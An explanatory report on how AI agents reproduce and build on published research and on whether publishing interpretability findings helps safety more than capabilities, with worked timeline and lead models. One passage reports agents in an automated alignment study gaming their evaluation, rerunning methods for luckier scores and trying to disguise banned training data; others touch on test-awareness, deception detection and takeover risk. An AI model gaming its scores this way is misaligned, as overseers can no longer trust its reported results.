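The modded-nanoGPT contest allows something close to a direct measurement of absorption, because each record comes with the code that set it. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), Zhao, Magka and colleagues turned the first 21 records into 19 tasks. An agent receives the training script for one record and tries to match the speed of the next. It may also get a hint about the change, in the form of pseudocode (an outline of the new code), a description in words, or a mini-paper in the style of a research article. The score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

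(t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_new)

If the next record cut training time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent cuts it to 9, the agent scores 50%. Without a hint, the agent has to discover an improvement itself, so the rise in its score when it gets a hint shows how much the description helps.

Zhao and colleagues tested four models from early 2025. Without hints, each recovered less than 20% on average. The table shows how two of them did with hints. Each range runs from the worst to the best of five ways of organising the agent's search.

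| Hint | OpenAI's o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% |
| Description in words | 16–26% | 6–10% |
| Mini-paper | 12–25% | 9–20% |
| Pseudocode and description | 27–38% | 20–28% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% |

Pseudocode helped o3-mini far more than the mini-paper did, which fits Cohen and Levinthal's expectation that ready-made knowledge spreads faster than knowledge readers must work out. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs.

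Giving the models more to read did not always help. One record relied on a software module that was probably too new to be in the models' training data. When Zhao and colleagues added an explanation of the module with examples, o3-mini's score on that task fell from 10% to 6%. The model also had trouble building on its own work. Starting from the original script, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third.

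*PaperBench* (Starace and colleagues, 2025) set agents the broader task of replicating 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, including writing the code and running the experiments. The papers' authors helped write the detailed marking schemes. The best agent scored 21% on average. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), which used a cheaper version of the test, reports that two of the agent designs improved little after the first hour. That version marks the code without running it, so it cannot show whether the results hold.

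These scores are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, examined publicly available models and concluded that abilities relevant to AI research had also become harder to measure.

### From reading to experiments

A newer study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), tested whether agents could go beyond reproducing a method and develop a better one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, had agents reduce ten failures in open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

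Four "librarian" agents first searched the web and read papers. For each method they found, they wrote down the main idea and a recipe with the settings needed to reproduce it. Five research agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read the survey and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and sent it to a separate evaluator. They could not copy answers from a stronger model. On each benchmark, the evaluator measured how much of the room for improvement the method had used:

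(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is a geometric mean, so a method scores zero if it fails to improve on just one benchmark.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%.

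The contest was uneven because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison of ability. The check for side effects was also weak, since it could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points in instruction-following scores. Those scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

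Even so, the agents used published research, including research on model internals. To stop models from complying with disguised harmful requests, they combined safety training with edits to the refusal direction, which researchers had found in models' activations. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing web access made no detectable difference. Each comparison used single runs, so the drop of about nine points may be partly due to chance.

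### Choosing what to test

Agents did well in that study partly because they could find out within an hour whether an idea worked. In an earlier Anthropic project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also found that agents beat human researchers at training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, a problem with a clear score. Research is harder to automate when testing an idea takes a lot of resources and someone has to choose which ideas to test.

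In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested this kind of judgment with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, a model had to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human expert.

With only 92 pairs, a model whose true accuracy is anywhere from about 50% to 70% could plausibly score 60%. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposal would succeed. One critic estimated that the human judges spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. TASTE is good evidence that models don't share experts' preferences, but weaker evidence that they would choose worse experiments. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead used reviewers' soundness scores as the standard for 1,099 machine-learning proposals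 reconstructed from conference submissions. They say that judging an idea before using computing power on it is a fundamental bottleneck that existing tests rarely measure.

### Which steps become faster

Six steps lead from a finding to a capability gain, and agents probably speed up the first three most. They can notice a relevant paper, reproduce its method in another model and turn it into a code change. They can also compare the change with simpler methods if someone has chosen good baselines and the test needs little compute.

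If agents raised the pass rate at each of the first three steps from 50% to 90%, and the other three stayed at 50%, about 1 in 11 findings would complete all six steps instead of 1 in 64. That is almost six times as many, even without any help from agents on testing in large models or deployment.

The later steps take computing power as well as labour. The agents' 150 attempts, at half an hour each, take about 75 hours on one graphics processor. If each attempt needed a training run a thousand times as large, the same search would take 75,000 hours. A researcher with the judgment to rule out bad ideas in advance would then save a lot of money by needing fewer runs. Small tests can't always replace that judgment, because some gains disappear in larger models and others appear only there.

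Agents also need supervision for their scores to be meaningful. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same method to get a luckier result, but some agents tried to disguise banned training data. None of the 39 attempts produced a winning method.

### How much faster Anthropic's research has become

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives an idea of what agents can do for a company that has everything else it needs. METR spent eleven weeks with the company, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the main measure was an index combining many benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025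 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this might change.

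The public cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted evidence that included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was holding research back. Anthropic's reason for the redactions implies that it thinks competitors could use even an evaluator's description of its research, but this does not show that they could. The published figures also do not separate the benefit of reading outside papers from the benefit of writing code faster.

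### Cheap expertise or scarce computing power

If agents make expertise cheap, small organisations should gain most, because they had the least of it. The August study gives this prediction some support. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the computing power for training. A small company could afford that, and it could use Claude Opus 4.8 because the model had been released.

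The opposite prediction is that computing power and the best unreleased models become the limit, so that frontier laboratories gain most. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why faster labour alone has a limited effect. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour L and experimental computing power C matter equally, the rate of progress in algorithms is proportional to

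√(L × C)

Ten times as much labour then produces only about 3.2 times as much progress, unless computing power also grows. Working backwards from METR's estimate, Cotra concludes that AI may already have multiplied the effective labour of Anthropic's researchers by about ten. This figure is very uncertain. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the removed evidence.

The same formula can be used to compare the two predictions. In this invented example, a laboratory starts with 100 units of labour and 10,000 of computing power, and a small team starts with 1 unit of labour and 100 of computing power. Only their labour changes.

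| Effect of agents on labour | Laboratory's progress | Small team's progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Ten times as much for both | 3,162 | 32 | 100 |
| Laboratory × 10, small team × 100 | 3,162 | 100 | 32 |
| Laboratory × 100, small team × 10 | 10,000 | 32 | 316 |

If the small team and the laboratory have equally good agents, the ratio between them doesn't change. The small team catches up only if agents supply expertise it didn't have before, and it falls further behind if the laboratory has better agents or can run many more of them. Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), roughly estimates that the laboratories have something like 10,000 times the computing power for running AI that outsiders use. Wildeford also points out that the companies' unreleased models are stronger than the public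 ones.

In a further test by Chen and colleagues, agents using Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 over about 60 hours. The best result scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, close to the 72% scored by the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Researchers outside a frontier laboratory could not have run this test even with the same agents, because they would not have had the early version to train.

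The evidence currently suggests that the laboratories are better placed to improve the most capable models, because those improvements depend on large experiments. Small teams probably gain more, relative to where they started, from repairs and savings that they can test on a few processors. But nobody has measured the acceleration in small teams as METR did at Anthropic, so the comparison is still mostly theoretical.

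### Old papers with new readers

Agents can also search research published years ago that nobody followed up. Testing 1,000 old findings in a small model, at half an hour each, would take 500 hours on one graphics processor. Findings that nobody noticed or had time to reproduce could therefore become useful without anyone publishing anything new.

The agents in the August study mostly chose popular methods when their proposals weren't restricted. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals followed an approach from one 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that another model rated as novel, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 out of 100, compared with 36 for the human ideas. This method did at least as well on the benchmarks but worse in the behavioural audit. A developer can therefore push agents away from the best-known methods, but the resulting method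 won't necessarily be better.

Many old findings also went unused for good reasons. Agents can't make a steering method useful if it works worse than a prompt, or an optimiser if its advantage disappears in large models. They are more likely to help with findings that went unused because nobody finished the work.

An agent may not have to search for an old paper, because its underlying model may have learned the method from published text during training. This might be why removing web access hurt the agents' results so little in the August study. If so, withdrawing a paper after models have been trained on it would do little to stop agents from using the finding.

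## Does publication help on balance, and how timelines change the answer

A decision to publish may have effects years later because AI agents can revisit old papers, and nobody can take a paper back once others have copied it. In 2023, safety researchers argued about whether the safety benefits of publishing outweigh the harm from speeding up AI capabilities. They considered faster progress harmful because it leaves less time to learn how to control powerful AI.

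The case against publishing rests on three claims: understanding a system makes it easier to improve, making AI more capable is easier than making it safe, and many more people work on capabilities than on safety. Published findings about model internals would therefore mostly help capabilities.

### Whether understanding makes models easier to improve

In April 2023, the safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan described several ways in which interpretability could improve capabilities. Changing a network to make it easier to interpret might also make it perform better, though they knew of no case where this had happened. A finding might give designers an idea for a new architecture. A tool that shows whether a model has learned a concept could let developers fine-tune the model in fewer rounds. *The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023) quotes their main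 evidence that two recent capability papers had cited Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation, which the papers' authors had confirmed. The H3 case shows, however, that a core motivation may account for only a small part of the gain.

Hobbhahn and Chan also gave the main reply, which is that most past gains came from broad ideas combined with trial and error, and few came from a detailed understanding of networks. Later estimates by Gundlach and colleagues are consistent with this, since neither of the two changes that produced most of the efficiency gains came from research on model internals.

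*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a blog post from Stanford, counts the study of outliers and attention sinks as interpretability and credits it with "numerous fundamental improvements". This supports the idea that understanding models helps improve them. But efficiency researchers made many of these discoveries themselves, so the example gives safety researchers less reason to keep a paper private.

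Trial and error could also become less practical as models become larger and more expensive, so researchers may turn to interpretability for ideas. One commenter relayed this argument in the discussion of Nate Soares's *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). A hint about which change to try first is worth much more when a test costs $1 million than when it costs $100.

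Interpretability might also help companies without suggesting any new architecture. In *Some Thoughts on Mech Interp* (2025), a software engineer outside the field expects it to correct embarrassing mistakes in existing models. Better products would bring more revenue and investment to companies racing to build stronger models. Alibaba's work on stray Chinese words is one such repair, but the fault affected fewer than one in a hundred answers and probably didn't deter many investors.

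Stephen Casper of MIT pointed out in 2023 that interpretability often reduces a network's performance. Methods that force a network to keep concepts apart, or to pass information through a narrow bottleneck, tend to make it worse at its task. The software engineer thinks interpretability could first raise capabilities and later hold them back, much as showing every step of a sum helps a pupil who is learning arithmetic but slows down one who has mastered it. If that is right, developers could use interpretability to improve their models and then stop keeping them interpretable, leaving safety researchers with stronger systems and less insight into them.

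### Who gains more from the same finding

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), a post about H3, called publishing interpretability research both risky and extremely valuable. One commenter judged the field harmful on balance, arguing that alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend, is harder than improving capabilities and has fewer people working on it, so a finding equally useful for both will mostly be used for capabilities. The commenter knew of only one new alignment method that had come from interpretability, an early form of steering. Another participant suggested model editing as a second.

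Someone else replied that a new finding doesn't necessarily help more with the easier problem. If there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more may hardly matter, but if there are almost no ways to make AI safe, finding one that works could matter enormously.

Suppose capability researchers have 1,000 useful ideas a year and safety researchers have 20. A paper that adds five ideas to capability research and one to safety research helps capabilities more in absolute terms, but it raises capability output by 0.5% and safety output by 5%. The percentages matter more if the main question is whether safety keeps pace with capabilities. This argument holds only if safety researchers can use the finding, and they have so far produced few tools that make leading systems safer.

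Publishing also brings people into the field. Newcomers can learn from open work, academics can build careers on it, and critics can find its mistakes. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, wanted a large and thriving field and was willing to accept some capability gains to get it. In Nanda's view, a capability researcher who switches to interpretability is a gain for safety even if some of the new work has other uses. Publishing can also draw people toward capability work, since Anthropic's papers on circuits inspired the designers of H3 and Hyena.

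Secrecy may especially hinder the development of tools. A commenter on Soares's post compared interpretability software to cars and programming libraries, which improved through thousands of small changes by the people who used them. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months ahead of schedule in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models.

Soares accepted that secrecy hinders research and thought the field still needed to grow. Open sharing could in principle bring powerful AI sooner and still improve the odds of a good outcome, though Soares doubted it does so in practice. Soares wrote that people who want AI research kept private should worry about open capability research long before they worry about open interpretability research.

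Nanda thought that choosing what to research mattered more than choosing what to publish. He argued that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. Casper likewise thought that work too risky to publish was often too risky to do. Christopher Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, wrote that the company treated no research area as automatically safe to publish and weighed each release separately.

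### Whether safety and capability value rise together

By 2023, interpretability had produced few capability gains. Hobbhahn and Chan warned against taking much comfort from this, because they thought a method's usefulness for capabilities was probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment. Interpretability might have been harmless only because it was not yet very useful for either.

Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, held a stronger version of this view. Bushnaq thought that reliably detecting deception might require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. Developers had found current architectures mostly by guesswork, so that understanding would probably reveal much better ones. Soares thought the field was not yet close to dangerous insights, but he too expected it to start finding serious capability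 improvements before it succeeded at making AI safe.

If this is right, the lack of harm from publication so far is only weak evidence that it will stay harmless. Suppose that fully understanding model internals would double the efficiency of AI training, and that researchers have 2% of that understanding. If the benefit grows in proportion, their work has raised efficiency by 2% so far, which nobody could detect among the other improvements. Likewise, a lack of safety results would not show that the research is useless for safety.

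Publishing helps on balance if the safety benefit is larger than the harm from added capabilities, even when the two are strongly correlated. If the benefit is always twice the harm, publishing better research does more net good, but if it is always half the harm, publishing better research does more net harm.

Individual findings suggest that a finding's usefulness for safety is only loosely correlated with its usefulness for capabilities. The discovery of attention sinks led to large memory savings but to no comparable safety tool. Anthropic found directions inside a model that represent its suspicion that it is being tested. These directions helped in an audit but have no obvious use in making a model more capable. General theories of how networks compute seem more likely to help with both safety and capabilities, because many later projects can build on them.

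The commenter who thought the field harmful therefore recommended targeted work, such as studying what a model values and how training changes it. The objection in the same discussion was that targeted work helps only with known problems, while a broader understanding might reveal new ones. This matters especially for safety, because a developer can see when a model scores badly on a programming test but may have no test for a form of deception nobody has thought of.

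The field has since moved closer to engineering. In 2023, Nanda hoped the field would admire people for understanding models and not for improving them. The Stanford post now recommends looking for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. Nanda, Casper and Bushnaq also co-authored the 2025 research agenda by Sharkey and colleagues, which includes faster inference and better training among the field's goals. A paper with these goals is harder to defend as safety research that helps capabilities only by accident, though its co-authors may not agree with every line.

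### Why a few publications carry most of the effect

Hobbhahn and Chan expected most findings to have little effect on either safety or capabilities and a few to have very large effects. Someone who publishes five minor results without causing harm has therefore learned almost nothing about whether a major result would be safe to publish.

A small sample of publications can miss harm as easily as it can miss capability gains. If 99 publications each do 0.1 units of good on balance and one does 20 units of harm, the total is about 10 units of harm. But a random sample of ten has a 90% chance of including only good ones. A rule about whether to publish therefore matters mostly for the rare important publication.

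Researchers also lose less by being cautious if they reserve caution for the work most likely to be exceptional. Hobbhahn and Chan thought basic insights into how networks work carried the most risk, methods for detecting something in a model carried less, and a paper describing one more circuit carried very little. Nanda thought newcomers worried far too much, since a first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research, let alone a dangerous breakthrough.

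However, nobody can reliably recognise the exceptional finding in advance. Anthropic's paper on induction heads described a simple copying mechanism that transformers learn on their own, so a reviewer might well have judged it useless to engineers.

### A model of timelines and lags

A publication's benefits and costs count only if they come in time. The timeline is the number of years left until AI is powerful enough for the main risks and benefits to be decided. A lag is the time between a finding's publication and its first effective use for some purpose. An illustrative model made for this reference combines them:

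net = σ · max(0, T − L_s) − κ · max(0, T − L_c)

T is the timeline in years, L_s is the lag before the finding helps safety, and L_c is the lag before it helps capabilities. Once each use begins, it adds σ units of safety benefit or κ units of harm from increased capabilities per year. The max function returns the larger of its two values, so a use that would begin after T adds nothing.

The table compares two invented findings. The one that helps safety first has σ = 1, κ = 1.5, L_s = 1 and L_c = 3. The one that helps capabilities first has σ = 1, κ = 0.5, L_s = 3 and L_c = 1.

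| Timeline in years | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps safety first | +1 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −4 |
| Helps capabilities first | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +5 |

With a timeline of 15 years, the finding that helps safety first brings 14 years of safety use, a benefit of 14 units, and 12 years of capability use, a harm of 18 units. With a timeline of two years, only its safety use has begun, so short timelines favour publishing it. They count against publishing the finding that helps capabilities first, because its capability use begins before the timeline ends and its safety use may not.

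The length of the timeline changes the net sign only when the use that begins first is also the weaker one. The use that begins later then catches up at

T = (κL_c − σL_s) / (κ − σ)

which gives seven years for the finding that helps safety first and five for the other. If a finding helps safety both sooner and more strongly, it does good on any timeline long enough for the safety use to begin. When powerful AI arrives before either use begins, the result is zero. Casper raised something like this possibility in 2023, suggesting that this kind of research might not be decisive either way, especially on short timelines.

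The result also depends on what would have happened without the publication. Consider the finding that helps safety first, and suppose another group would have published it a year later. The counterfactual effect is then the net value for T minus the net value for T − 1. With a two-year timeline, this is 1 − 0 = +1. With a five-year timeline, it is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, even though the finding's total effect over five years is positive. On the five-year timeline, publishing a year earlier adds a year of each use, which brings 1 unit of benefit and 1.5 of harm. Over 15 years, the net harm is 0.5 units, compared with 4 if no one else would have published the finding.

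When the timeline is uncertain, a finding's value has to be calculated for each possible timeline and then averaged, weighted by probability. If the timeline is equally likely to be two years or 15, the expected value of the same finding is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. Using the average timeline of 8.5 years instead gives −0.75, which understates the expected harm by half.

### Superposition, a case where nearer AI may favour publishing

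The commenter who thought interpretability harmful on balance argued that solving superposition would greatly help alignment in the short term. But the commenter thought it would do more harm than good if artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people across most tasks, was still far away, and that a solution looked better the closer such AI was. This resembles the case of a finding that helps safety first. The commenter gave no time lags or other numbers, but the argument makes sense if safety researchers could use a solution quickly while designers needed years to turn it into a better architecture.

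A vector of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions. Superposition would let a network store more features than that by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how this works in small networks. One network had to store five features in two dimensions. It stored only the two most important when the features occurred often, but when they were rare it stored all five by pointing them towards the corners of a regular pentagon.

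To read the strength of feature i, the network takes the dot product of its vector h with the feature's direction d_i:

h · d_i = a_i + Σ a_j (d_j · d_i)

where a_i is the true strength and the sum covers all the other features j. The sum is interference. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31 and the others have one of −0.81. If a single feature is active with a strength of 1, its two neighbours appear to have strengths of 0.31 and the remaining two appear to have strengths of −0.81. The network can remove these false readings by subtracting 0.31 from everything and setting negative results to zero. The active feature still reads 0.69.

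This fails when two non-neighbouring features are active together, because each reading falls to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and the subtraction erases both. The arrangement therefore suits rare features. If each feature is active 1% of the time, an active one coincides with at least one of the other four about 4% of the time. If each is active 10% of the time, that rises to about 34%.

Elhage and colleagues also found that small networks can do simple calculations on features in superposition. They suggested that a real network may behave like a noisy copy of a much larger one in which every feature has its own place. This helps explain why solving superposition could aid both safety and capabilities. Safety researchers could search a complete list of a model's features for signs of deception, while designers might find a way to get the same result with less interference or computation. Hobbhahn and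 Chan speculated that a breakthrough might reduce the computation transformers need about tenfold. They thought a solution that explained how transformers store features was more likely to do this than one that only listed them.

Sparse autoencoders are a partial solution at best. Researchers often report that a model keeps more than 90% of its performance when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations. Bushnaq explains in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that such figures can mislead because they usually compare the result with a model in which all the activations at that point are zero. Suppose a model's prediction loss is 2 normally, 3 with the autoencoder, and 13 with zeros. The autoencoder then recovers (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or 91%, of the performance, although the increase from 2 to 3 can undo most of the model's training. Bushnaq estimated that adding one good autoencoder usually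 reduces a model to about the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

Bushnaq also doubts that a single list of features can describe a model. A model might represent 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space whose dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. One circuit might look up facts about elephants, while another responds to anything furry. Describing the activations as animals makes the elephant circuit simple but gives the fur circuit a separate connection to every furry animal. Describing them as attributes does the reverse. A solution might therefore have to start from the model's circuits instead of its activations.

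Interference was still a major obstacle in July 2025, when *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) called it a central issue for anyone who wants to move from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to explaining the model in general. The commenter's argument therefore still concerns a future discovery.

### Which use comes first

The documented lags don't show whether safety or capability uses usually come first. H3 appeared less than ten months after the paper on induction heads, and the lag for efficiency findings ranged from zero to four years. Researchers were already steering models through their activations in 2023, and Anthropic used the technique in its 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests a lag of about two years for safety uses. But this is a single case, and companies disclose safety uses more readily than capability uses.

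The safety lag for a full understanding of models now looks longer than many researchers had hoped. Nanda told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview that the most ambitious form of the research was probably dead. He saw no way to reliably understand what AI systems are thinking before competition pushes companies to deploy systems at or above human level. Amodei was more hopeful that year but also thought that interpretability had to advance quickly if it was to mature in time to matter. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced that they had turned to problems they could make progress on sooner.

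In the model, a short timeline favours practical projects because their benefits start sooner. Suppose an ambitious project would bring 3 units of safety benefit a year after six years, while a practical one would bring 1 unit a year after one year. Leaving aside any harm from advancing capabilities, if powerful AI is five years away, the practical project brings 4 units by then and the ambitious one brings none. If it is 15 years away, the practical project brings 14 units and the ambitious one 27. The ambitious project is better only if powerful AI is more than 8.5 years away.

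In 2023, Bushnaq wanted researchers to set up confidentiality agreements and secure ways of sharing results before they needed them. Goodfire lists an open paper from June 2025 in which Bushnaq and colleagues split a model's weights into simpler parts. Bushnaq's views on secrecy may not have changed much, since publishing the paper is consistent with Bushnaq's earlier view that existing methods were too weak to be dangerous.

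AI agents could shorten both lags, but perhaps the capability lag more, since it is easier to build quick checks for memory savings than for a kind of deception that nobody knows how to measure. For the finding that helps safety first, if agents halved the capability lag from 3 years to 1.5 and left the safety lag at one year, the net effect would turn negative at 2.5 years instead of seven, and the value on a five-year timeline would fall from +1 to −1.25.

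### What the model leaves out

The model uses a fixed timeline, but capability gains can shorten it. That would leave less time for everyone else's safety research and reduce the publication's own benefit. Suppose the finding that helps safety first is worth 1 unit on a five-year timeline, and all other safety research is worth 15 units a year. If the capability gain brings powerful AI one month closer, the world loses about 1.25 units of other research, which is more than the finding was worth.

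Soares's commenter was willing to give up six months for better tools. That loss would also matter more on a shorter timeline, since six months is about 3% of a 15-year timeline and a quarter of a two-year one. On a very short timeline, however, a new publication has little time to speed up AI progress by that much.

The assumption that benefits build up steadily may also be wrong. A test for deception could provide almost no benefit until developers use it on the first system dangerous enough for the result to matter. In that case, the benefit depends mainly on whether the test is ready by then, and additional years of use add little.

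The finding that helps capabilities first might instead bring a single safety benefit of 5 units, if its safety use is ready in time, rather than a benefit each year. Its capability use still begins after one year and does 0.5 units of harm a year. The net value is still −0.5 on a two-year timeline, but becomes 5 − 2 = +3 on a five-year timeline and 5 − 7 = −2 on a 15-year timeline. The lags are the same as in the table, but a long timeline now makes publication harmful on balance.

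## How unequal absorption changes the answer, and what selective publication can do

In the timeline model, every capability gain counts as the same kind of harm, no matter which developer makes it. But developers absorb findings unequally, so a publication can also change how far the leader is ahead of its rivals. People disagree about whether a longer lead is good, so they may disagree about publishing a paper even when they agree on how much each developer would gain from it.

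### A leader six months ahead

Suppose that one developer would build very powerful AI in 24 months and its closest follower in 30. A finding saves the leader g_L months and the follower g_F months. The frontier, meaning the most capable AI that anyone has, then moves forward by g_L months, and the lead becomes

6 + g_L − g_F

The table shows three invented findings, with all figures in months.

| Finding | Saves leader | Saves follower | Leader finishes in | Follower finishes in | Lead |
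|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader uses it better | 2 | 0.5 | 22 | 29.5 | 7.5 |
| Both use it equally well | 2 | 2 | 22 | 28 | 6 |
| Leader already had it | 0 | 2 | 24 | 28 | 4 |

The total saving is largest when both developers use the finding equally well, but the lead then stays the same. If the leader already had the finding, publication cuts the lead by a third and doesn't move the frontier, assuming the leader doesn't react. If the leader skips a month of testing because its rival is closer, the frontier moves forward by a month even though the leader learned nothing from the publication.

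Nobody has shown that a finding about model internals saved a frontier laboratory two months. But a two-month saving would matter, because by one measure the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the frontier in early December 2026.

### Why people disagree about a longer lead

A leader can use its lead to work on safety before anyone else catches up. Amodei argued in 2025 that democracies could use part of a lead over China to improve interpretability before they built truly powerful AI. He thought even one or two years could determine whether a reliable way of inspecting models was ready in time. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks safety plans partly by how much time they provide. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, the US government one to three years, and a leading company acting alone two to nine months.

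A company in that position benefits from the finding that the leader uses better. It gets 7.5 months instead of six to study a powerful system before a rival has one, although the rival gets there half a month sooner. If the leader already had the finding, it gets only four months, and the rival gets there two months sooner. Someone who trusts the leader to use its lead for safety might therefore prefer the finding that moves the frontier forward.

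However, the leader may not slow down. Amodei doubted that even companies in democracies would slow down, because AI is worth so much money. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers a leader that is 1 to 12 months ahead and assumes it would accept a large risk of AI takeover to improve its chances of winning. The plan for this case is meant to make good use of limited resources but does not ensure a high degree of safety.

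A long lead could also concentrate power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a few people could gain exclusive access to AI that could help them seize control of a country. They list concentration between AI projects as one risk factor. For someone worried about this, a finding that helps the follower catch up may be the better one to publish.

A shorter lead can also spread benefits. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown expect wider access to bring a greater variety of products, and individuals and small research groups to explore uses that companies ignore. But dangerous capabilities would spread too, and society would have less time to prepare defences after the leader discovers one and before others reach it. A close race may also leave no room for caution. Amodei thought that if the United States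 and China reached powerful AI at the same time, any slowdown would be essentially impossible.

### Access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown describe how cheaper AI affects developers with different budgets. In their model, a developer that invests i dollars in training gets performance

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into computing operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Better hardware improves f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Either improvement makes a given level of performance cheaper (the access effect) and also raises the performance that a given budget can buy (the performance effect). *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had earlier described the same two effects for methods that need less training data.

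The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the performance effect helps the biggest spenders at the same time. If a capability costs $2 billion to train today and the cost halves every year, a developer with a budget of $1 billion can afford it in one year, a company with $100 million within five and a group with $1 million within 11. By then, the largest developer's money goes about 2,000 times as far as it does today, so it can train a far more capable model.

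If a published finding halves the cost of the capability for all three developers, each can afford it about a year sooner. The frontier moves forward and the gaps between them stay the same, just as they do when a leader and a follower use a finding equally well.

Followers catch up when better performance stops being useful. Handwritten-digit recognition passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further efficiency gains help latecomers more than the leader. But in markets such as financial trading, a very small advantage can be worth a lot, and the leader may keep most of the reward. Leaders can also widen the gap by increasing their budgets faster than others or keeping their improvements secret while reading everyone else's.

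### Whether algorithmic gains grow with scale

Equal access to an algorithm does not mean equal benefit if the algorithm works better with more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They also trained "retro" transformers without four improvements made after 2017, including newer activation functions and ways of encoding a token's position. For each type of model, they tuned the learning rate at several sizes and fitted a curve for the prediction loss:

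L = 1.9 + aC^(−α)

C is the computing power used in training, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no amount of computing power can remove. A larger α means the model improves faster as C grows. Modern and retro transformers had nearly the same α, so the four improvements seem to help large and small developers by about the same factor. Transformers had a larger α than LSTMs, so their advantage grows with computing power.

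The efficiency gain from switching between two such methods grows in proportion to

C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

For example, if α_old is 80% of α_new, the exponent is 0.2, and a developer with a million times as much computing power gets a gain about 16 times as large.

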